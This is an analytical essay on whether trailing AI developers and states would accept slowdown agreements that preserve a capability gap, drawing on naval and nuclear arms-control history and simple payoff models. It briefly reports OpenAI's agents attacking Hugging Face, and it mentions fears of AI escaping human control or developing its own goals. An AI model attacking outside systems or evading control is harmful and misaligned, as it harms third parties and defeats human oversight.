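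An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. A freeze would keep the companies in their current order, as Bellamy says. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Readers can accept both points without trusting Bellamy or Amodei. Motives matter more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Anthropic's original schedule.

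Bellamy wants to compete on capability, so he was bound to dislike an agreement that kept the gap in place. Cohere's answer is the most informative about trailing developers, because Cohere isn't trying to build the most capable model and a slowdown at the frontier would hardly change its plans. Frosst still opposed it because he expected it to make the leaders' advantage permanent. A company can evidently accept a capability gap and still object to a rule that would stop it from trying to close the gap later.

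## What arms-control history shows about accepting inferiority

Governments have faced the choice that Bellamy and Frosst feared, but over weapons rather than AI models. Several times in the past century, a militarily stronger state asked a weaker one to sign an agreement that would have kept it behind. Weaker states mostly refused when they expected to catch up within a few years. They signed when they expected to do worse without an agreement, or when they got something valuable in return.

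### Three Japanese ships to five American

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that he proposed that the powers stop building, scrap ships he named, and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. The resulting treaty of February 1922 was a *ratio agreement*, meaning one that sets unequal limits for the parties. Japan could keep three tons of battleships and similar large warships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept.

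Japan had wanted a ratio of 7 to 10. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at 7 to 10, but 67% larger at 6 to 10, the ratio Hughes demanded.

Hughes knew that Japan would accept less tonnage than its negotiators were requesting. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau in New York was reading the delegates' telegrams, and the U.S. National Security Agency says they showed this. Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the U.S. Army. Hughes could therefore insist on his ratio with little risk that the Japanese would go home.

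Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, obtained a ban on further fortification of American, British and Japanese islands in much of the Pacific, which the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes as compensation for Japan's lower ratio. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because he expected Congress to refuse money for the bases anyway.

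Katō also had reasons to want a limit, even one that left Japan with the smaller fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as the Japanese one, and that an arms race would have heavily burdened Japan's economy. The United States was much richer, so without a treaty Japan might have ended up well below a 6-to-10 ratio.

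Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet wanted this treaty to support its conciliatory foreign policy and fiscal restraint, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan obtained almost 70% of the American tonnage overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Opponents organised protests, and in November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds.

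The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* records that the United States then warned that it might no longer be bound by the ban on fortifications, since Japan had violated another of the Washington treaties. Japan therefore risked losing the ban, which was its compensation for accepting the lower ratio.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. *Full Security* (1934), a newspaper report of its official statement, quotes Japan's demand to replace the ratio with "an agreed common upper limit," which would have let it match the American and British fleets. The Japanese ambassador in Washington said his country would scrap half its navy to get such a limit, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934). The United States and Britain refused. They also had to defend other oceans, so equal fleets would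 have left Japan stronger in its own region. Japan walked out of the next naval talks in January 1936. Its spokesman denied that it meant to build up to the British and American level, as *Naval Policy* (1936) reports, but the following year it began work on the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built.

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), compares Japan's exit from the interwar naval treaties with Germany's rejection of the limits imposed on it at Versailles. He thinks both arrangements collapsed because groups that found the inequality unacceptable came to power, not because of the inequality itself. A follower can therefore stop accepting a gap even if the gap stays the same.

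### Refusing when parity is near

The Soviet Union was further behind in 1946 than Japan had been in 1921, because it had no atomic bomb. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic energy activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

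Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to halt its bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Moscow proposed instead that states first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then agree on controls. Neither side yielded, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Huntington finds it natural that Moscow described the American plan as a device to keep it from developing nuclear weapons.

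Huntington found that the stronger side in an arms race usually proposes to keep the current ratio or pause building, while the weaker side asks for parity or for deep cuts by everyone. Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a pause in naval building between 1912 and 1914, when Britain was well ahead, and the Germans saw no advantage in it. Bellamy and China Daily made much the same objection to American proposals in 2026.

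In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to sign. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China would not test one until 1964. Both still needed tests to develop their weapons, while the signatories had already carried out hundreds. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly.

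The Chinese charge had some truth. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. During the test-ban talks, President Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Moscow would help stop the Chinese bomb. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Both signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, after each had finished a last series of tests.

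### From the missile freeze to SALT

In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union and proposed that both sides freeze their numbers. The Soviet Union refused, but in 1972 it signed SALT I, which included a five-year freeze on missile launchers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to satellites, which by then allowed each side to count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

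But the Soviet Union had also caught up in the meantime. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, while the 1972 freeze left it with about 2,350 launchers to America's 1,710. Satellites and parity arrived in the same years, so we can't tell from these two negotiations which mattered more. Satellites let the two sides check the agreement, and parity helps explain why Moscow wanted one.

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers because they left the United States with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. The United States was still hardly inferior, since it had more bombers and, with several warheads on many of its missiles, about twice as many strategic warheads. In 1972 the Senate nevertheless adopted Jackson's amendment urging that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Two years later, the two governments agreed on an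 equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers.

The Senate's reaction shows how hard it is to defend unequal limits at home, even for a country that is ahead in what matters. The measure the parties choose can also make one of them look inferior. If AI developers agreed to limit computing power, a company with better methods but fewer chips would similarly seem to have lost.

A leading state may also want several things from one treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A follower that accuses the leader of seeking advantage may therefore be right even if the leader also fears war.

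### The states that gave up the bomb

The largest case of accepted inferiority is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. About 190 states have joined.

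Most of the states that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not about to build them. The treaty assured them that their neighbours would not build a bomb either, which was worth more to many of them than an expensive arsenal of their own. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons, but they had American protection. They could rely on the leader for what they lacked, as Apple does through its contract for Google's models. Even so, they took years to ratify the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to keep the option of a bomb and never joined, and North Korea left in 2003.

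The nuclear powers delivered less disarmament than the other members had hoped. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 by 1986, mostly American and Soviet. The total has since fallen steeply, to about 12,187 according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who track arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists. That decline may now be ending. Defence Industry Europe quotes Hans Kristensen as saying that the nuclear states are sidelining their disarmament commitments and even walking away from them.

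Nearly all the weaker members have stayed in the treaty anyway. They can't force the nuclear powers to disarm, but leaving would risk sanctions and a race with their neighbours. So the treaty has lasted mainly because its weaker members benefit from one another's restraint. Trailing AI developers could have a similar reason to accept limits if each worried as much about the other trailing developers as about the leader.

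### China's small arsenal

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 but kept its arsenal small for more than half a century, though no treaty required it to. Its government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and said it would keep only the minimum it needed for national security. In 2020 the Pentagon still estimated the Chinese stockpile to be in the low 200s of warheads.

China could probably have built many more warheads. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen and colleagues, China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s. Its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium were still large enough in 2023 for perhaps 1,000 warheads. For decades, then, China seems to have held material for several times as many warheads as it made. This is much better evidence of acceptance than is usually available for an AI company, which may trail by choice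 or because it lacks chips.

Huntington's distinction between absolute and relative goals explains how such restraint is possible. A state with a relative goal wants a certain ratio to its rival's forces, so it must respond whenever the rival builds more, while a state with an absolute goal wants enough forces for a particular purpose. If a few surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, a tenfold disadvantage in warheads may not matter. Huntington warns that states sometimes claim an absolute goal to hide a relative one, and that a purely absolute policy can make a state complacent.

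China has since either raised its estimate of how many warheads are enough or changed its goal. Kristensen and colleagues put its stockpile at about 620 warheads in 2026, roughly three times the Pentagon's figure for 2020. China has also built about 350 new missile silos. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported that production had slowed and the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024.

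Outside forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have a mixed record. American military intelligence projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020. Both figures were far too high. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has more recently tended to underestimate the growth of China's arsenal. He cites the American general in charge of nuclear forces, who said China had outpaced every previous estimate.

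Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's nuclear expansion will bring it level with the United States, whose stockpile they put at about 3,700 warheads in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Some American officials think China does want parity or more. According to Semafor's summary of his argument, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that looking weak was encouraging American assertiveness. If he is right, the old arsenal might still have deterred an attack but no longer served China's wider political aims. China has declined to join arms talks with the United States and Russia because, it says, their arsenals are far larger.

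### How arms races end

Huntington lists 13 arms races between 1840 and 1958. The editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 classified the 12 that had ended. Five led to war, after about five years on average. Three ended in an arms agreement after about 11 years, and four petered out after about 20. Huntington concludes that war is most likely early in a race, before the two sides have adjusted to each other. The averages alone can't prove this, because a war ends a race that might otherwise have lasted longer.

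An arms race can end gradually when the weaker side stops trying to change the ratio of forces. From the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, the French navy was about two-thirds the size of the British one. France then tried to catch up for 25 years, failed, and returned to the old ratio for two more decades without any treaty. After 1912, Germany likewise accepted having 10 large warships for every 16 of Britain's. Huntington thinks a state can accept defeat in an arms race if losing doesn't damage its vital interests.

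The French attempt is also a good example of leapfrogging. France had fewer wooden sailing ships than Britain, so it concentrated on new types. By 1858 each country had 29 fast steam battleships. France then began building ironclads, wooden ships protected by iron armour, while the British navy was still ordering large amounts of timber. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads finished or under construction, and Britain had seven. But Britain copied the new approach and had more money, coal and iron, and by 1866 it led again by 19 to 13.

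This experience fits Huntington's distinction between races in quantity and races in quality. When both sides add more of the same weapon, the richer side builds up a lead that the other can hardly overcome, but a new weapon that makes the old ones obsolete gives the follower a fresh chance. Huntington therefore expects rapid innovation to keep rivals close. This may apply less to AI, where developers also compete in quantity, since both new methods and more chips improve a model. And if a model helps to build its successor, the leader starts the next round with an advantage.

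Huntington also thinks partial catching up is seldom worthwhile. He says that the challenger aims for parity or superiority in nine races out of ten, and that the German navy's first programme before 1914 is the most prominent exception. A somewhat smaller disadvantage in battleships was worth little in a war. But an AI company that halves its gap can win customers it would otherwise have lost, so it has a reason to narrow the gap even if it never expects to close it.

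Huntington argues that successful arms agreements are usually narrow and form part of a wider settlement. Argentina and Chile ended a naval race in 1902, when both were running out of money, and agreed in the same package to send their border disputes to arbitration. He also argues that a state that gives up more than its rival on weapons must be compensated on something else. Katō's ban on fortifications is a clear example of such compensation.

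### Why inspection is hard to accept

Arms-control bargains would save both rivals the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals still don't always make them because the openness a party needs to prove that it complies may also show its rival how to attack it.

A simplified version of their model shows how much openness an agreement needs. A state has promised not to build a weapon. Cheating costs it $k$ in each period and succeeds immediately with probability $\lambda$. If it doesn't succeed, its rival detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. The weapon would be worth $W$ to the cheater, compared with having no agreement. The agreement saves the two sides a total of $S$, which is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after a violation. Ignoring the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise if

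$$\left[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\tau\right]S \;\geq\; \lambda W - k.$$

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. The table uses invented values, with $S=40$ and $k=5$.

| Value of the forbidden weapon | Chance of immediate success | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 22% |
| 200 | 20% | 84% |
| 100 | 40% | 79% |

Doubling either the weapon's value or the speed of cheating roughly quadruples the detection rate an arms-control agreement needs. One extra battleship changed the balance little and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could detect cheating well enough for the Washington treaty. But aircraft factories and trained men could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and the great powers never agreed on comparable limits for air and land forces.

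Inspectors could have checked those forces, but Britain did not want them to see how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low and that Britain was safe only as long as other countries didn't know. Inspection might also have led France to stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A party that is weaker than others think therefore has a special reason to refuse inspection.

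By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and had little left to hide, but it still refused inspectors full access. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear espionage. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors also needed to enter the palaces where he lived and question the office that ran his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A trailing AI developer that keeps its promises may likewise turn inspectors away because it fears espionage.

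Better inspection methods can solve part of the problem. A 1987 treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but it came to fear what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, and the two sides settled for more limited access. At one Soviet missile factory, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

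Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the Baruch Plan less well. In their model, two states always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use, because the stronger side can offer the weaker one enough to make it comply. In 1946 inspection would have exposed Soviet secrets, but Moscow also objected to the plan's terms. A state that values parity for its own sake may reject every offer the stronger side is willing to make.

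### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several scholars think nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, 2021) studies the years around the Baruch Plan and finds that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, though that support may be shallow or cynical. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Matthijs Maas, 2019) argues that norms and institutions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though many states had wanted them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, AI treaties would be no harder to check than past nuclear ones.

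In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) rejects the comparison because he considers AI more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. No treaty could have kept Japan at three-fifths of the American level of electrification, and Japan would have been foolish to sign one. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but their argument also gives reason to doubt the comparison. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

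The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is probably that an inferior nuclear arsenal can still deter an attack. China's 620 warheads can destroy American cities even though the United States has six times as many. A second-best AI model is also good enough for many commercial uses, which is why companies like Cohere can accept a gap. But it may not be good enough for national security, because a fairly good model provides little protection if a rival's model finds flaws in computer systems that one's own model misses. Governments may therefore find a gap in AI harder to accept than a gap in warheads.

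AI models also change much faster than weapons do. The naval ratio set in 1922 still roughly described the fleets eight years later, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. Thieves can copy a model's file, and a follower can distil the model without stealing it. France could see that armour worked, but it still had to make its own. Leaders in AI would therefore find it harder to preserve a gap by treaty, and inspectors would have less time to catch a violation. Chips are easier to count than models, and Baker's optimism depends on them.

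Finally, companies rather than governments build most of the models. Katō could accept fewer battleships in exchange for a ban on fortifications because his government had interests in both. A company that falls behind has less to trade and may go bankrupt while it stays behind. Governments could negotiate on behalf of their companies, but they would then need to control those companies, and Katō's successors couldn't control their own army.

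Arms-control history is most useful for judging when a trailing side will accept inferiority, because the timing depends less on the kind of technology. Japan in 1922 expected to fall further behind without a treaty, and it signed. The Soviet Union in 1946 and 1964 and China in 1963 expected to catch up soon, and they refused. These are only a few cases, and the states that refused did catch up, which makes their confidence look better founded than it may have been. Chinese AI developers in 2026 fall between these cases. They are only about six months behind and still hope to catch up, like the Soviet Union in 1964, but their shortage of chips could leave them further behind, as Katō feared would happen to Japan.

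## What each form of agreement offers a trailing developer

An agreement to slow AI can take five broad forms, each with a different effect on the capability gap. A developer that has accepted trailing could tolerate most of them, but one that still hopes to lead will object to any that keeps developers in their current order.

### Five forms

Suppose a follower is six months behind a frontier that moves at a steady pace, and an agreement lasts one year.

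Under a *freeze*, both sides stop. When they start again, the follower still needs six months of work to reach the point where the leader stopped. It has lost a year in which it might have caught up, but it hasn't fallen further behind.

An *equal delay* makes every developer postpone its next model by the same amount, say three months. The follower stays six months behind, but if progress is speeding up, the gap in points still grows. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

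A *ratio agreement* sets unequal limits, and its effect depends on what it limits. A treaty might, for example, allow China three-fifths of American computing power, like the naval ratio of 1922. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. At equal capability, a follower at its limit would then do its own research at 77% of the leader's speed, and would keep losing ground except where copying made up the difference. But the United States now has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States stopped at its present level, China could expand nearly tenfold before reaching its limit. So a ratio that looks humiliating could leave China better off than it is today, provided it could get the chips.

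Under a *common ceiling*, the leader has to stop at the limit while the follower continues. At its old speed, the follower would catch up in six months, or in 12 months according to Gan's model. If the ceiling is far above the present frontier, though, the leader reaches it first and has the most capable models to itself for a while.

A *waiting period* that applies only to models that advance the frontier narrows the gap more slowly. If it delays the leader by two months over the year and the follower keeps up its pace, the gap shrinks from six months to four. Once the follower reaches the frontier, it has to wait too, so the rule helps it catch up but not overtake the leader. A foreign developer not subject to the law would never have to wait and could take the lead.

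### Which form each proposal takes

NPR reports that Susan Rice has proposed a freeze in which the United States and China would stop training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted, but it would apparently have as much say as the United States over when to end it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training a model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Training runs above $10^{22}$ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more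 capable, and the restrictions might last for decades.

The MIRI treaty would set the same limit on training for every developer, but that limit is below the present frontier, and developers could keep using the models they already have. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with about 66 times the permitted computation and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with about six times. A Chinese developer could not legally train another K2.5, let alone a match for GPT-5, so the treaty would work much like a freeze for a follower. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, presumably because the United States could no longer extend that lead.

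The AI Futures Project's Plan A is closer to a true common ceiling. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A follower would have years to reach that level. The plan also makes research transparent during the pause, which would give the follower the leader's methods.

OpenAI's thresholds set a shared limit on capability that rises whenever developers can show adequate safeguards. Trailing developers can catch up at each threshold while the leader works on its safeguards. They may then get stuck there, because a company with little money for safety research will find it harder to satisfy the assessors.

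Amodei's proposed law combines such thresholds with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effect of the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). If it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls both figures highly uncertain. Based on these estimates, the waiting period alone would probably not let a developer six months behind catch up before AI research is fully automated.

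Britain wants the G20 to sign the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. None of these limits capability, so the compact would not directly change the gap. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain hopes members will sign it in November 2027, though Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

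After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs (2026) recounts in *Trump on superintelligence*. His Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little, and neither government has so far described a limit on capability.

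| Proposal | Closest form | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Rice's negotiated freeze | Freeze | It stays |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Common limit on new training that works like a freeze | It mostly stays |
| Plan A | Common ceiling | Followers can draw level |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Common ceiling that rises with better safeguards | It narrows at each threshold |
| Amodei's proposed law | Waiting period and safety thresholds | It narrows for developers outside the rules |
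| Manchester Compact | None of the five | No direct effect |

None of these proposals contains an explicit ratio. Amodei's comes closest, because the export controls he wants to keep would hold Chinese developers to a fraction of American computing power. But China would not have agreed to that ratio, and it would have no guarantee that the United States would respect a limit on its own computing power.

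### If the leader slows down alone

A trailing developer gains most when the leader slows down without asking for anything in return. The gain depends on the size of the lead and on how much of the trailing developer's progress comes from copying. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

Let the leader be $L$ months ahead and let it slow to a fraction $v$ of its normal speed. If the rival continues at full speed, it closes $1-v$ months of the gap every month and draws level after

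$$T = \frac{L}{1-v}$$

months. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by $(1-v)T = L$ months. With a lead of six months and a leader at half speed, the rival draws level after 12 months and the leader has gained six months of delay. The total delay equals the lead however gently the leader slows down. Slowing less only spreads the same delay over a longer period.

If the rival copies the leader, it takes longer to catch up when the leader slows down. Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that half slows with the leader. When the leader moves at half speed, the rival moves at three-quarters of its old speed. It closes only a quarter of a month per month, so it needs 24 months to close a six-month gap, and the leader gains 12 months of delay.

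That calculation assumes that copying depends on the leader's current speed. In Gan's model, copying depends on how much the follower has left to copy, which gives a different answer. The table compares the three assumptions for a six-month lead. Each entry gives the months until the follower catches up, with the leader's delay in parentheses.

| Leader's speed | No copying | Half copied; copying slows with the leader | Half copied; copying fades as the gap closes |
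|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 (6) | 48 (12) | Never; the gap settles at 3 months |
| 50% | 12 (6) | 24 (12) | Never; 0.8 months remain after two years |
| 25% | 8 (6) | 16 (12) | 13 (10) |
| 0% | 6 (6) | 12 (12) | 8 (8) |

In the last column, a leader at half speed advances at the same rate as the rival's own research, so the rival gets very close but never catches up. A leader that halts loses its lead after eight months, because the rival can keep copying existing models. If copying works as Gan assumes, a leader can gain more delay by slowing moderately than by halting, and a follower that wants to overtake should prefer that the leader halt.

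The American lead is shorter than the delays some people want. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Scher and colleagues think that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next country caught up. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe requires many years, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

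A short halt by the leader could still be useful. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone halts for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A two-year pause would reduce the risk to 7%. These results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced AI. If the other country continues until it has completed its own, the risk is 79% even with the two-year pause.

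People who want an international agreement disagree about whether the United States should slow down first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. In Plan A, the international agreement comes before serious domestic rules, but the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that starting with domestic rules may be better in practice. Slowing first gives China part of what it wants before China has promised anything. But it also shrinks the gap, which may make China more willing to agree, since the Soviet Union accepted a missile freeze only after it had caught up.

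### When a follower prefers a freeze to a race

A follower may accept a freeze even if it expects to catch up, provided it thinks the race is dangerous enough. Gan's payoffs show how much the follower's beliefs matter. Survival is worth 1 and full control a further 4. A race lowers each country's payoff by 0.8 and carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, while a joint pause lowers it by 0.2 and carries a 10% risk.

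Gan assumes that a country's share of control is the same in a race as in a pause. A follower that expects to catch up would dispute this, because a freeze would hold it back. Suppose it expects half the control if the race continues, but only a share $\varphi$ under a freeze. It prefers the freeze if

$$0.9\,(1+4\varphi) - 0.2 \;>\; 0.6\,(1+2) - 0.8 = 1.0,$$

which is true when $\varphi$ is more than one-twelfth. If the follower thinks racing carries only a 20% risk, it needs a share of at least a quarter. If it thinks racing is no more dangerous than pausing, it needs a third. A government that fears catastrophe will therefore accept a much weaker position than one that doesn't.

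Some Chinese officials have begun to express such fears. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reports that in September China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the newspaper that this reflected private thinking in Xi's government. In November an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

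Treaty proposals often assume that governments fear AI enough to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments regard the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. It also says that small changes in the gap between the leading state and the next may affect their incentives to sign. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

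### Promises that depend on a rival

Companies have made their own promises to hold back, but often with conditions. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to press reports, Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

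When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It would even consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the new condition showed that competition, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

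It is unclear whether OpenAI's clause still applies after the security incidents of 2026, but the company paused in September without waiting for its rivals.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends a similar exception. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

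Each of these conditions is understandable, but together they can prevent anyone from slowing down. If every company pauses only when it has a significant lead over all its rivals, at most one has to pause at a time, and none has to when the leading companies are close together, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in 2026.

A follower's condition can also conflict with the leader's. Suppose the leader will pause only if it is at least three months ahead, and the follower will join only if it is at most two months behind, because it doesn't want to lock in a large gap. No gap meets both conditions, so the two can't agree to pause, and each can truthfully blame the other's condition.

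If two companies each promise to pause once the other has, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. Agreeing to pause at the same time would solve this, but each company would need proof that the other had stopped. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards to match a less cautious rival, so one careless release can lower standards elsewhere. If every developer had such a clause, the least cautious one would in effect set the standard for all.

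A company can break the deadlock by acting without conditions, as Anthropic sometimes has. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's later steps are much smaller. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Steps this small hardly help a rival, so a company risks little by taking them, but they also achieve less.

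### What could buy a follower's consent

The leading state may need more persuading than the trailing one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers when two states would enter an AI treaty. It finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may want to join, and that if it doesn't, the trailing state could offer it concessions.

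A leader that is likely to win a race may reject an equal agreement but accept one that favors it. In a simplified example, suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 2.5, and losing it is worth nothing. The race carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.4$ from racing, so it rejects an equal agreement. The follower can expect only 0.35. If they divide the agreement's total value of 2 so that the leader gets 1.5 and the follower 0.5, both get more than they can expect from racing.

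The follower in this example signs an unequal treaty because it expects to lose the race. If it had a 50% chance of winning, it would expect 0.875 from refusing and would reject a share of 0.5. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) believe that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. In the example's terms, such a threat would lower the payoff China expects from refusing. But export controls have already given Beijing a reason to prepare for American pressure.

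The leader could also make joining more attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for a joint research laboratory and for sharing AI resources with countries that are behind. Countries with internationally certified AI rules would also restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack them. A country that stayed outside would then lose customers as well as access to the shared research and resources.

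Access to the leader's models would suit a country that mainly wants to use AI. It would be a real concession to China, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve, and it would give Chinese developers more opportunities for distillation. But it could also hurt those developers, who would lose customers to better American models, and Washington could withdraw access at any time.

Chips would be worth more to China but riskier to offer. Gan calculates that giving a follower six months behind as much computing power as the leader would cut the time it needs to catch up with a frozen leader from 12 months to 4.4. The leader would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter the follower from cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's second essay instead supports three bills on chip controls.

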